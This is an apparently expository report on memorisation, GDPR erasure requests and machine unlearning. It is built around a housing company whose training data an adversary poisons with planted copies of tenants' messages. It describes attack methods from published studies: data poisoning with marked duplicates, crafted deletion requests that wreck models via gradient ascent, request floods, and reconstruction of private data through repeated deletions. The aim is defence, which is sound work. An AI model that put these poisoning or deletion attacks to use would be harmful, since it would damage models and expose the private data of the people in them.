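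The company treats the record as memorised if p(s) is at most the chosen false positive rate. Even if s beats every control, p(s) can't fall below 1/(N + 1), so a rate of 0.1 percent requires at least 999 controls. With 999 controls and a rate of 1 percent, a message has to beat the tenth-highest control.

Suppose that 2 percent of the messages that appeared once pass this threshold, compared with 9 percent of those that appeared twice. The first figure is close to the 1 percent that would pass by chance, but the second suggests that the copies made the tenants' messages easier to detect. The company should then remove the copies and retrain the model.

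The comparison is fair only if the controls resemble the messages under test. All the repeated messages come from one advice office, which may deal with unusual cases, so the company should take some controls from that office. If it sets aside 99 of the office's 600 messages, the strictest false-positive rate it can use for that comparison is 1 percent. Setting aside a thousand controls removes about 2 percent of the company's training data, which is probably an acceptable loss.

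The reply-drafting model needs an extraction test too. The usual test gives the model 50 tokens of a training text and checks whether it produces the next 50, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). Many of the tenants' messages are shorter than 100 tokens, so the company would have to use shorter pieces, which are easy to guess. When Cooper and colleagues asked a large model to produce ten-token endings from Wikipedia, it got 7.54 percent right for articles in its training data and 1.84 percent for articles it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore good prediction.

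The prompt also affects the result. Carlini and colleagues extracted 33 percent of their passages with 50 tokens of context and 65 percent with 450. In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, however, short prompts from the start of a text worked best, especially on smaller models, and recall dropped sharply when the prompt began later in the text. The company should start its prompts at the beginning of each message and try several lengths.

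A clean result does not prove that the messages are safe. Cooper and colleagues stress that a record below the threshold may still be memorised in a way that another prompt or score would reveal. The false positive rate applies to each record separately, so if the company tests 600 messages at a rate of 1 percent, it should expect about six false alarms. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that an adversary can also use planted text to make membership tests give wrong answers.

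### Limiting memorisation during training

Differential privacy offers the strongest guarantee. It requires that training with or without a given record produce nearly the same distribution of models. The usual method caps how far any one record can shift the parameters at each step, then adds random noise. The bound has the same form as the one for certified unlearning, with a factor e^ε and a small allowance δ. Lowering ε or δ requires more noise.

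Tramèr and colleagues expect the guarantee to stop their attack because it holds whatever else is in the dataset, including an adversary's mislabelled copies.

But the guarantee covers one record at a time. If a message appears k times, removing it completely means removing k records, and the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 1, the factor is about 2.7 for a single message, 7.4 for a message with one planted copy, and 22,000 for a message that appears ten times. Carlini and colleagues therefore call differential privacy ineffective for highly duplicated data.

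If an owner removes duplicates before differentially private training, whether one record stays in the data depends on whether another record is there. Debenedetti and colleagues show that this dependence invalidates the formal privacy guarantee. An owner who wants the guarantee has to account for deduplication as part of the training procedure. An owner who only wants lower risk in practice is probably still better off using both deduplication and differentially private training.

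Differential privacy also slows training and usually makes the model worse. The effect on the model is greater with a small dataset, which has fewer records to average out the noise. Al Mamun and colleagues found that differential privacy stopped poisoned language models from writing out the secrets directly, but a different kind of query still recovered them at noise levels that left the model useful.

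Tramèr and colleagues tested a simpler limit, a cap on each record's loss (the measure of error used in training). A moderate cap barely affected detection without planted copies, but it made additional mislabelled copies useless or even harmful to the adversary at low false positive rates. A much stricter cap reduced detection without planted copies almost to chance, but it lowered the model's accuracy from 91 to 87 percent, and planted copies still raised the detection rate up to threefold. The moderate cap is easy enough to try on the housing company's topic model.

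Wei and colleagues recommend training on more data and putting sensitive records early in the run. The housing company can't easily find millions more tenants' messages, but it could train the reply-drafting model on the tenants' messages first and on general text afterwards. The model might then lose some of what it learned about housing.

Language models can also be trained with the Goldfish loss, which leaves some tokens out of the training objective so that the model is never trained to predict an entire passage. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) describes a deliberately extreme test, with 100 passes over 100 Wikipedia articles. The model memorised 84 of the articles word for word with ordinary training and none with the Goldfish loss. *Apertus* (2025) used the method for models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters and found no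 verbatim memorisation of book extracts that appeared up to 128 times in the training data.

The Goldfish loss prevents long exact quotations, but it doesn't necessarily prevent detection. In the Wikipedia test, the model still reproduced sequences of words from the articles, with gaps, that were about twice as long as those from a model that had never seen the articles. A tenant's diagnosis may be a single word, so the company would still have to check whether the model's output reveals it.

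## Deciding whether to act on a deletion request

Some months after the housing company releases its model, it receives a letter that lists rows 50,001 to 50,600 of the training file. The sender asks the company to delete those messages and their influence on the model. Before it thinks about how to delete anything, the company should answer six questions, starting with those that take the least work:

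1. Is the requester who they say they are?
2. Is the record about the requester, or does it belong to them?
3. Was the record in the training set?
4. Does the company have a copy from another source?
5. Does a duty to delete apply?
6. How far does that duty reach?

### Who has a right to deletion

In the EU, the duty to delete personal data comes mainly from the *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. Article 17 gives a person the right to have an organisation erase personal data "concerning him or her", regardless of who uploaded them. Someone who publishes a copy of a tenant's message gains no right to have the copy erased, but the tenant has a claim to the erasure of both the original and the copy because both are about her.

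The advice office is in a weaker position than the tenants. The GDPR protects people, so an organisation can't invoke Article 17 for itself. The office could forward requests from tenants who have authorised it to act for them, or it might have a claim under copyright or a contract with the charity.

The tenant also needs one of the grounds in Article 17, which the law firm Fieldfisher reproduces in *Article 17 Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)*. The first is that the organisation no longer needs the data for its original purpose. The second is that the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis remains. (Fieldfisher's text is the British version of the GDPR, so a British company would start from much the same duty.) A company that downloads a public dataset has rarely asked anyone in it for consent. It would more likely rely on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that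 requires it to weigh its interests against the tenants'. A tenant can then object for reasons specific to her situation, and the company has to stop using her data unless it can show compelling grounds that override her interests, or needs the data for a legal claim.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission lists exceptions to the right to erasure in *The right to erasure (Articles 17 & 19 of the GDPR)*, including freedom of expression and compliance with a legal obligation. Another covers research, but only where erasure would probably "render impossible or seriously impair" its objectives, as quoted by the consultancy DATUREX. Losing one message out of 50,000 would hardly have that effect.

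The exception for legal claims could matter more. If the company kept the adversary's re-upload as evidence, it also kept the tenants' messages. It could argue that it needs them to defend itself, but it would struggle to justify keeping the full text if a list of row numbers and matches would serve as well.

Under Article 12, the company can ask for more information if it reasonably doubts the requester's identity. It normally has a month to report what it has done, and if it refuses, it has to give reasons and mention the right to complain to a regulator. According to the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Chapter III*, the company can refuse a "manifestly unfounded or excessive" request, but it has to prove that the request is one.

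In March 2026 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how this applies to requests made in bad faith. Someone had signed up for the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a German optician, and asked to see their personal data less than two weeks later. The optician refused because it saw the request as part of a wider pattern. The court held that an organisation can reject even a first request if the requester's only aim was to create the conditions for a damages claim, as the law firm Heuking explains in *ECJ* (2026). The organisation has to prove that this was the aim. The threshold is strict and will be hard to meet in practice, according to datenschutz notizen's *When access requests become abusive*.

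A person who plants copies and then asks for their deletion in order to accuse the company is doing something similar. But the court was ruling on a request for access, and it may not treat erasure the same way. The company will also rarely be able to prove a motive when the request arrives. It has a safer reason to refuse if the requester has no right to the messages.

The GDPR itself may change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed a negotiating position on amendments (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). One amendment would state expressly that developers may train and run AI models on personal data on the basis of legitimate interest (Cornelißen, *Daten-Omnibus*, 2026). The Council would keep the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). None of this is law in December 2026, as the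 European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. Unlawful training is another ground for erasure, and a tenant will find it harder to argue if the legitimate-interest amendment passes.

The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people a similar right to request deletion, as Cohen, Kohen and colleagues (2026) note in *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning*. In the act's original 2018 wording, that right covered information that a business had collected from the consumer. The housing company got the messages from a charity's dataset, so it could have argued that the right didn't cover them. California has since amended the act, so a company with Californian records should check the current text before relying on this argument.

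### When the adversary asks

Suppose the adversary signs the letter with a real name and encloses a copy of a passport. The passport may convince the company of the person's identity, but it doesn't connect that person to any of the messages, because the charity removed the names from its file.

The adversary could quote all 600 messages word for word, but so could anyone who downloaded the file. The adversary could also prove control of the account that uploaded the enlarged dataset, but that would count against the claim, because it shows that the adversary copied messages written by hundreds of tenants. The company should ask on whose behalf the adversary is writing. If the tenants haven't authorized the adversary to act for them, the claim fails at the second question, except for any message the adversary wrote as a tenant.

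A cleverer adversary might send 600 letters in the names of 600 invented tenants. The company then needs to ask each requester for something that isn't in the public file, such as the date they sent the message or a confirmation from the advice office. Honest tenants can usually provide this, though it takes some effort.

The company should still answer the third and fourth questions, because it will need the answers if the dispute continues. Its table of sources shows whether it trained on rows 50,001 to 50,600 or removed them first. The table also shows that each of these rows has a counterpart in the charity's own file. The company has no duty to this requester, so the sixth question doesn't apply.

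The reply should give the reason for refusing and state that the company still uses the charity's published data, which contains the same messages. The drawback is that this confirms to the adversary that the company trained on the dataset. But a letter sent before anyone has tested the model is good evidence against a later accusation that the company only pretended to delete something.

### When a tenant asks

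Now suppose the letter comes from the tenant who wrote the message in rows 8,114 and 50,231. She gives her name and asks the company to delete her message.

The company can't find her by name. Under Article 11 of the GDPR, if an organisation can show that it is unable to tell which records concern a person, the right to erasure doesn't apply until that person supplies information that identifies them. She could forward her original email or ask the advice office to confirm which message is hers. Asking for her passport would be a mistake, because it would give the company more of her personal data without showing which message she wrote.

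Once she has identified the message, the company has to look for copies itself, which settles the second question. She probably doesn't know about row 50,231, and nobody can expect her to list copies that a stranger made. The company should search for exact copies by hash and for altered copies with the methods it used before training. If it deletes only row 8,114, it still holds a copy of her message and hasn't fulfilled her request.

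If the company ignored every request to delete duplicated records, it would also ignore this tenant's request, because her message is a duplicate. Article 17 has no exception for data that an organisation holds twice.

If she objects to the company's use of her message and the company has no overriding reason to keep it, the company must delete both rows and any copy in the archived re-upload that it doesn't need for a legal claim. The charity made the message public, so if it has to erase her message, it must also take reasonable steps, given the available technology and the cost, to tell other organisations that she wants them to erase their copies. The host may have no list of downloaders, so the charity might be able to do little more than post a notice on the dataset's page.

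### Duties over the dataset and over the model

Erasing the rows is the clearer part of the duty. Whether the company also has to change the model depends partly on whether the model itself contains personal data. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took up this question in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). It concluded that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. To count as anonymous, a model has to meet two conditions, allowing for all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use:

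- the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set is insignificant;
- the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, on purpose or by accident, is insignificant.

If a model meets both conditions, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to running it. The company could then erase the tenant's two rows and leave the model unchanged. The topic model might qualify, although it could still be open to membership inference. The reply-drafting model is less likely to qualify. A company can't just declare its model anonymous. Regulators will look at its documentation, which would include the results of the tests it ran before release.

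If the model does contain personal data, the law is less settled. The opinion deals at length with models whose developers used personal data unlawfully. A regulator can fine such a developer or order it to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, the regulator can order it to erase the whole dataset or the model, as long as this is proportionate. The regulator may consider the risk to the people concerned, the seriousness of the breach, the amount of data, the cost and feasibility of the measure, and whether retraining would correct the problem. A regulator seems very unlikely to order the housing company to destroy its model over one tenant's message.

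The opinion contains much less about a company that trained lawfully and later receives a valid objection. Shrishak's report for the same board treats the data's influence on the model as something the company must also delete. That seems the better reading if the model can reproduce the message. But neither document settles how much influence may remain, or whether an approximate method of removing it is good enough. The opinion guides regulators, and a court could still disagree with it.

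Companies that use someone else's model also have duties. The letting agency that fine-tuned the housing company's model should make an appropriate check that the developer didn't build it with unlawfully processed data. The EDPB expects the check to cover where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach, in a level of detail that depends on the risk. The housing company may also have to tell the agency when it erases data, and the agency might then need a new version of the model.

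The EDPB also suggests voluntarily accepting erasure requests even if none of the legal grounds applies. The housing company could do this for tenants, but it should still check whose message it is, or the adversary could use the policy too. Another voluntary measure is to let people report that a model has memorised their data and explain how to reproduce the result. Such a report can show that a message influenced the model, but not that the requester has any right to the message, since the adversary could produce one too.

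### Requests for records that were never in the training set

The third question, whether the record was in the training set, also matters for security. In *Unlearn and Burn* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an adversary wrecks an image classifier by asking the owner to delete pictures that the model was never trained on.

The attack exploits gradient ascent, a common approximate method for removing records from a model. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by changing the parameters to increase the error on those records. The adversary starts with real training images and simulates what deleting them would do to the model. They then alter the pixels slightly, in whatever direction makes the model worse on all the images it should keep, and repeat this many times. The altered images look almost the same as the originals. The owner accepts them as a deletion request, runs gradient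 ascent on them and damages the model.

Huang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, with deletion requests for 10 to 100 images. When the adversary had full access to the model, accuracy on new images fell as low as 3.6 percent on CIFAR-10 and 0.4 percent on ImageNet. Requests for ten images lowered accuracy by an average of 80 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 35 on ImageNet. Requests for 100 images lowered it by an average of 88 points on ImageNet.

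Adversaries who could only query the model's error also did serious damage, though the paper's figures for this case are inconsistent. The abstract reports a final accuracy of 8.5 percent on CIFAR-10, but the largest drop in the detailed results is 42 points. An adversary can also prepare the images on a substitute model. Ten images made this way lowered the real CIFAR-10 model's accuracy on the images it should have kept by 48 points on average, but 100 images lowered it by less than 4 points.

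Model owners can defend against the attack by comparing each submitted image with the training set and rejecting any that differ too much, but this can also block honest people who submit slightly different versions, such as a photograph saved again with more compression. Huang and colleagues tried six such checks, including perceptual hashes, learned features and direct pixel comparison. When the adversary kept the changes small, the altered images were often closer to the originals than the honest recompressed ones were. A threshold strict enough to stop the attack would therefore have rejected honest requests too.

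A better defence is to use the submitted image only to search the training set, and to run the deletion on the stored image it matches. The adversary's altered pixels then never reach the model. The housing company can do the same with messages, and has nothing to delete if it finds no match.

When an adversary has planted a copy, however, such a search for the tenant's message returns two rows, 8,114 and 50,231. If the adversary altered the copy, either row could be the closer match. The company needs its table of sources to tell them apart, and it shouldn't let a program delete whichever row comes first.

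Adversaries can also do damage by choosing which real records to have deleted. Huang and colleagues drew 3,000 random sets of ten genuine training images and deleted each set using gradient ascent. Deleting an ordinary set left the model with an error of 3.8 percent on the remaining images, but deleting the worst set left it with 30.9 percent. Model owners therefore have good reason to test a copy of the model after any approximate deletion, before putting it into service. Retraining from scratch largely avoids the danger from altered records, since removing a record that isn't in the training data changes nothing. Huang and colleagues tested only gradient ascent and two variants, so other approximate methods may be more or less fragile.

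### Many requests in a short time

Even genuine requests can damage a model if the owner handles them one after another. *FIT to Forget* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes an adversary who poses as an ordinary user and sends a language model's owner a rapid stream of deletion requests. Each request triggers another edit to the parameters, and the errors build up.

The researchers tested up to 300 successive deletion requests on five language models. The requests concerned invented personal details, copyrighted-style texts and harmful statements, and none were chosen to cause damage. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, on a general-knowledge test and a set of school mathematics problems. The reference model never learned the material in the requests.

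| Model | General knowledge | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 66.0% | 58.8% |
| After 300 requests, gradient ascent | 24.4% | 0% |
| After 300 requests, FIT | 65.6% | 57.0% |

The general-knowledge test has four options per question, so the model edited with gradient ascent did no better than guessing. FIT, the method the paper proposes, limits the damage by skipping parts of a request that repeat earlier ones, picking a gentler or harsher deletion method depending on how strongly the model depends on the text, and changing only the quarter of the layers that matter most for that text.

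The filter for repeated requests is relevant to planted copies. It first looks for earlier requests with similar wording, then checks whether the new text still affects the model's error. The second check is there because "My name is Alice" and "My name is Bob" are nearly identical but concern different people. Removing the filter lowered the forgetting score after 60 requests from 0.90 to 0.65, where 1 means a perfect match with the reference model.

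A company that uses such a filter should apply it only to the computation. Suppose the company has already deleted some planted copies when the tenant writes in about her original. The filter might classify her request as a repeat, even though her original is still in the file and the company still owes her an answer.

The housing company can avoid most of this by collecting requests and retraining once for the whole batch. The GDPR requires erasure "without undue delay", but a monthly batch is probably defensible for a small model. Language-model owners who can't afford to retrain have more reason to limit how many requests one person can send.

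### Risks to people who did not ask

Retraining protects the model, but it doesn't always protect the people whose records stay in the dataset. Cohen and colleagues show this with a median, the middle value in a sorted list. Suppose five tenants pay 500, 600, 700, 800 and 900 euros in rent, and a service publishes the median, 700. The tenant who pays 900 then has her record deleted, and the service recalculates from the remaining four. Cohen and colleagues take the lower of the two middle values when the list has an even number of them, so the service now publishes 600, which reveals another tenant's rent even though the service followed the deletion request perfectly.

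A median is revealing even without deletions, so they also construct a case in which the first answer is safe. One version of the attack uses planted copies. Imagine a service that reports how many different values occur a number of times that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. The adversary wants to know which values are in the private data, where each occurs at most once. The attack goes as follows:

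1. The adversary plants copies of every possible value, in multiples of three.
2. The adversary has two copies of one value deleted. The number left from the planted copies is now one more than a multiple of three.
3. If the private data also contain that value, the total leaves a remainder of 2, and the service counts it. If they don't, the service doesn't count it.
4. The adversary has one more copy deleted, which restores a multiple of three, and moves on to other values.

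The service can make any single answer safe by adding random noise to it. But unless the noise is large, the adversary can reconstruct the private data by asking about many overlapping groups of values and combining the answers. The simple version of this attack needs about 3n² planted copies for n possible values. The main theorem concerns another task, in which the adversary needs only a few records, and that number can grow arbitrarily slowly as the dataset grows. That task can be solved with strong differential privacy if nobody deletes anything, but perfect retraining after each deletion exposes almost the whole dataset.

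These tasks were designed to prove a point, and a model that sorts messages by topic doesn't output anything nearly as revealing. Cohen and colleagues don't show that anyone could attack a trained neural network this way. Still, their result undermines the idea that perfect retraining protects everyone's privacy. Cohen and colleagues propose a different requirement: someone who sees the first model and then makes deletion requests should learn nothing more about the remaining data than the first model and the deleted records already reveal. Some useful services can meet this requirement, such as those that compute exact sums.

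This is another reason for the housing company to handle requests in batches. An adversary who sees one new model a month has far fewer versions to compare than one who sees a new model after every request.

### Requests that name a person

Several of these problems arise because the requester chooses exactly which data the owner will delete. In *From Anchors to Supervision*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose that requesters supply only a name or a short description. They argue that people shouldn't have to upload sensitive text to have it deleted, and that owners can't easily check a supplied set for other people's records or hidden triggers.

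MAGE, a method for language models, queries the model about the named person many times and keeps the details that recur, since a detail that comes up only once may be a guess. It then queries the model about each of those details to find more. From the results it generates two sets of questions and answers, one about facts to remove and one about related facts to keep, and passes them to an ordinary deletion method.

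In a test on famous people, the model's score on the facts targeted for removal fell from 0.68 to 0.33 with the best combination. But its score on related facts about the people around them, which should have stayed the same, also fell, from 0.69 to 0.40. A gentler combination left the score on related facts at 0.64 but reduced the score on the targeted facts only to 0.54.

Such a request would cover both the original and the copies, because it concerns everything the model has learned about the person. The adversary couldn't ask for the planted copies alone and then complain that the model still responds to them. But anyone can type in someone else's name, so the owner still has to check who is asking. The method also wouldn't help with the charity's file, which has no names in it. The company would have to let the tenant identify her message, and then find the copies itself.

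### Refusing, deleting one copy or deleting every match

If the company is still unsure who sent the letter when its month to respond is nearly over, it can refuse the request, delete only the rows named in the letter, or delete every row with the same content. The table shows who would bear the losses from each decision.

| Decision | If the adversary sent the letter | If a tenant sent it about her own message |
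|---|---|---|
| **Refuse** | Nobody loses data; the company may have to defend the refusal | The tenant, whose message stays in use; the company may also face a fine or an order |
| **Delete only the named copy** | The company, which pays for the deletion and may face the accusation anyway | The tenant, whose message stays in the other row |
| **Delete every match** | The advice office's tenants and others with similar problems, whom the model now serves less well | Nobody wrongly; the company pays for the deletion |

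Deleting only the named copy is the worst of the three responses to an uncertain claim, even though it looks like a compromise. It fails the tenant if she is genuine, because another copy of her record remains, and it gives an adversary the completed deletion that the accusation depends on. Approximate methods can also behave unpredictably when a copy of the deleted record stays in the training set.

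Deleting every match is the cautious choice for privacy, and it makes sense for a single sensitive message if the requester's claim is plausible but incomplete. Deleting the whole list does much more harm, because the company would lose 600 genuine messages, all from one office, and a stranger could repeat the trick with another office next month. If the company found out that it had been deceived, it could download the charity's messages again but not the law centre's unpublished letters, so it should demand stronger evidence before deleting the letters.

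The company should refuse a requester who can't show any connection to the messages, but only after asking for evidence and explaining what would count. If it wrongly refuses a tenant, it can correct the mistake later, though anyone who extracts her message in the meantime will still have it.

The company doesn't have to give the same answer for all 600 rows. If three tenants on the list prove that they wrote their messages, it should delete every copy of those three messages and refuse the other 597. It can also drop the remaining planted copies at its next retraining, because they add nothing to the model. It should record this as its own decision to clean the data, and tell the requester that the charity's originals remain in use. Otherwise the adversary could present the cleaning as a deletion that the company promised and failed to carry out.

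## Removing a record when its copy stays in the training set

Once the housing company has decided which rows to delete, it has to choose a method. If it removes both row 8,114 and row 50,231 for the tenant who wrote them, it faces the task that unlearning methods were designed for. The task changes if it removes only row 50,231, either because it gave in to the adversary or because its search missed the other row. A trained topic model gives the same answer for the same words, so unlearning can't change its answer for the deleted message without also changing it for the identical message that remains.

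*Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement* (2026) deals with a milder form of this conflict. It divides the data the owner keeps into "adjacent" records, which are correlated with the deleted ones, and "remote" records, which are less related to them. Deletion affects the adjacent records more, and an exact copy is the extreme case of an adjacent record.

### Retraining, Fisher forgetting and relabelling

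Ye and colleagues tested three unlearning methods on image classifiers: retraining from scratch, Fisher forgetting and relabelling. If the company retrains from scratch without row 50,231, the new model can't learn anything from that row, but it still learns the same thing from its copy, row 8,114.

Owners can reduce the amount of retraining by planning ahead. Ye and colleagues mention SISA, a scheme in which the owner splits the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. A deletion then requires retraining only the model whose shard held the record. Copies make this less effective. With ten shards and random assignment, the tenant's two rows land in different shards nine times out of ten, and the company then has to retrain two models. A request to delete all 600 planted copies would almost certainly affect every shard.

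Fisher forgetting adds random noise to the parameters and varies the amount according to each parameter's importance. The measure of importance is the Fisher information, which is large if a small change in the parameter would strongly affect the model's predictions. For a parameter w_i it is roughly

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂w_i)²,

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to label y for record x. The owner then proceeds as follows:

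1. Compute F_i for every parameter. Ye and colleagues use the records to be deleted for this.
2. For each parameter, draw a random number from a bell curve centred on zero. Its spread depends on the fourth root of the Fisher information.
3. Add the number to the parameter.

The owner also has to set the overall strength of the noise. The method can't separate a message from its exact copy, because both have the same Fisher information.

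Relabelling, which trains the model further on wrong labels, can't separate the two rows either. Ye and colleagues chose the wrong labels at random. If row 50,231 gets the label "deposits", the model will start to file row 8,114 under deposits too. Training only on wrongly labelled records may also damage the rest of the model. The owner can try to repair the damage by training the model again on the remaining, correctly labelled data.

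### The marker test

Ye and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which contains more than 600,000 images of house-number digits. Their main model was a small network with four convolutional blocks, which detect local patterns in an image, and two more layers that combine the results. They marked 600 victim records and their 600 planted copies, deleted the copies, and counted how often the marker still worked.

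The table gives the results for CIFAR-10. The rows for Fisher forgetting and relabelling are for exact copies.

| | Accuracy on test data | Marker works on planted copies | Marker works on originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 68.62% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Retraining from scratch | 69.65% | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| Fisher forgetting | 68.64% | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Relabelling | 11.77% | 1.14% | 79.3% |

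The retrained model responded to the marker because 600 marked originals were still in its training data. Whether retraining failed depends on what a deletion is supposed to achieve. Relabelling almost eliminated the response to the planted copies, but it also made the classifier useless. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so random guessing gets about 10 percent right.

The results on SVHN followed the same pattern. After retraining, the marker worked on 99.96 percent of the deleted copies. Relabelling reduced this to 14.96 percent for exact copies and 0.85 percent for near-duplicates, but test accuracy fell from 87 percent to 17 and 9 percent respectively.

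Two of the figures in the table can't both be right as described. After relabelling, the marker worked on 1.14 percent of the planted copies and 79.3 percent of the originals, although the two sets were supposedly identical. A fixed model gives identical images the same output, so either the copies weren't exact or Ye and colleagues measured the two sets differently. The same problem appears on SVHN, where the figures are 14.96 and 100 percent.

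### The accuracy test

Ye and colleagues also ran a test that did not rely on the marker, comparing the model's accuracy on the deleted records with its accuracy on test data. A model that does better on the deleted records may still retain information about them. They repeated this test with a deeper network (a ResNet) and with 2,000 deleted records instead of 600. The table shows the results after retraining.

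| Dataset, network and number of deleted records | Deleted copies | Originals, still in the data | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network, 600 | 72.2% | 86.5% | 67.8% |
| CIFAR-10, small network, 2,000 | 67.8% | 89.5% | 68.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, 600 | 87.2% | 100% | 80.7% |
| SVHN, small network, 600 | 90.3% | 93.7% | 86.5% |
| SVHN, small network, 2,000 | 90.9% | 95.7% | 87.2% |
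| SVHN, ResNet, 600 | 100% | 100% | 94.4% |

In the first row, the model did 4.4 percentage points better on the deleted copies than on test data. Ye and colleagues attribute this mainly to the originals that stayed in the training set. The tables give no error bars, but with only 600 records, chance produces a typical error of nearly two points, so the gap is probably real, though the evidence is not overwhelming. When they deleted 2,000 records, the gap on CIFAR-10 disappeared, and the model scored 67.8 percent on the deleted copies and 68.0 percent on test data. They say these results closely mirror those for 600 records, which is fair for SVHN but not for this row.

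If the deleted copies had been exact, their column would match the originals' column. It doesn't, so the copies in most of these runs were probably near-duplicates. If so, the small network got 86.5 percent of the originals right because it trained on them, and 72.2 percent of the copies right because they resemble the originals.

Test data may also be a poor baseline for these records. Before any deletion, the small SVHN model correctly classified 84.8 percent of the planted copies and 87.3 percent of the test images. It had trained on the copies and their originals, so it should have been more accurate on them than on the test images. Perhaps the 600 records were unusually difficult, in which case a comparison with average test images understates what the model retains.

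The tables include no run without duplicates, so they can't show how much of each result comes from duplication. The researchers could have largely settled this by planting 600 marked images that had no counterpart in the dataset, deleting them, and measuring the same things.

Ye and colleagues suggest that duplicates make the Fisher information unreliable, or that Fisher forgetting favours unique records over duplicated ones. But in the marker test, Fisher forgetting only moved accuracy on test data from 68.62 to 68.64 percent and left the marker response unchanged. The noise it added was probably too weak to delete any record, duplicated or not. The test is therefore evidence against this setting of Fisher forgetting, but it provides little evidence about the effect of duplicates.

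### Removing the originals as well

An owner who finds the matching originals can delete them along with the copies. Ye and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, once with their own duplicate search, which found about half of the pairs, and once with a hypothetical perfect search that found them all.

| | Half found: test data | Half found: deleted records | All found: test data | All found: deleted records |
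|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 69.1% | 84.1% | 69.1% | 84.1% |
| Retraining from scratch | 68.8% | 75.9% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
| Fisher forgetting | 69.0% | 83.9% | 69.0% | 83.9% |
| Relabelling | 13.2% | 13.8% | 11.4% | 12.5% |
| Relabelling, then fine-tuning | 65.6% | 75.6% | 65.6% | 75.6% |

When every pair was found, the retrained model did about as well on the deleted records as on test data. The 1.8-point difference is within the range of chance for 600 records. This run was the closest in the experiments to one without duplicates, and retraining worked. When only half the pairs were found, the difference was 7.1 points. This comparison is better evidence than the main experiment for the effect of leftover originals, because both runs started from a model with the same scores.

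Comparisons with the main experiment are less reliable. The retrained model got 72.2 percent of the deleted copies right in the main experiment, where all the originals stayed in the data, and 75.9 percent in this one, where half of the originals were gone. Removing originals should have lowered the figure. But the starting models differed, and differences between runs may shift accuracy by several percentage points.

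Fine-tuning raised the relabelled model's accuracy on test data from about 11 to 65.6 percent, but it also raised accuracy on the deleted records from 12.5 to 75.6 percent. When the owner found every pair, the fine-tuning data should have contained neither the copies nor the originals. Yet the model was 10 points more accurate on the deleted records than on test data, compared with 1.8 points after retraining. Relabelling had apparently hidden the model's knowledge of those images without erasing it. This finding doesn't depend on duplicates, so it should concern anyone who relies on relabelling.

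Ye and colleagues also tried a variant in which the owner drops the originals from the file and applies the unlearning method only to the copies. For retraining, the two procedures are the same because the new model is trained on neither set. The approximate methods also gave similar results, although relabelling followed by fine-tuning did slightly better on test data when the owner found every pair (68.3 percent on test data and 77.6 percent on the deleted records).

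*Forgetting Similar Samples*, by Xu and colleagues, includes the missing comparison on a much smaller scale. Each of their image datasets had 500 pictures. They chose three target images and added five copies of each with small blocks blacked out. They then deleted the targets, retrained, and tried to reconstruct the deleted images from the new model's parameters.

The reconstructions still looked much like the targets when the altered versions were in the data, but not when they were absent. This is a fair demonstration that leftover versions matter. However, the blacked-out blocks covered only 5 to 30 percent of each picture, so an image reconstructed from an altered version would look like the target even if the model had kept nothing from the target itself.

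For image models, Xu and colleagues propose deleting the most similar images along with the target. They removed the three, five, seven or ten nearest images with each target. Once the five altered versions were deleted, the reconstruction no longer resembled the target. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, deleting five similar images lowered accuracy by 0.5 percent compared with deleting the target alone.

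In that experiment, the researchers knew that each target had exactly five near-duplicates. The housing company doesn't know how many a given complaint has. If it deleted the ten messages most similar to one complaint about a boiler, it might remove one planted paraphrase and nine complaints from other tenants.

### Federated and reinforcement learning

In the other two kinds of training that Ye and colleagues studied, the deletion itself lowered the model's performance. In federated learning on MNIST, removing the malicious participant's contributions by gradient ascent cut the shared model's accuracy from 98 to 18 percent with exact copies and to 39 percent with near-copies, while retraining kept it at 98 percent. In reinforcement learning, deleting a copied environment with the two approximate methods lowered an agent's reward in the victim's environment from 53.6 to about 42, compared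 with 51.5 after retraining.

### Fifty rewordings of one answer

The company's reply-drafting model is a language model, but Ye and colleagues tested only image classifiers and agents. Xu and colleagues studied the question in language models with up to 3 billion parameters.

The researchers took 50 question-and-answer pairs from a public safety dataset as targets and used another language model to produce 50 usable rewordings of each. These rewordings made up half of a 5,000-pair training set, which also contained the 50 targets and 2,450 other pairs. The researchers fine-tuned their models on this set, deleted one target while leaving its rewordings in the data, and asked the target's question again. They scored the result with ROUGE, which measures how many words the model's answer shares with the original.

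The eight unlearning methods came from four families:

- Gradient ascent increases the model's error on the target.
- Negative preference optimisation makes the unwanted answer less likely while keeping the model close to its earlier behaviour.
- Random answers are the language-model version of relabelling. The owner trains the model to answer the target's question with something arbitrary.
- Task vectors come from a second copy of the model that the owner trains very heavily on the target. The owner then subtracts the resulting change in the parameters from the original model.

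Six of the eight methods also included a step to protect the rest of the model, either by training on the remaining data or by keeping the model's predictions on those data close to what they were before.

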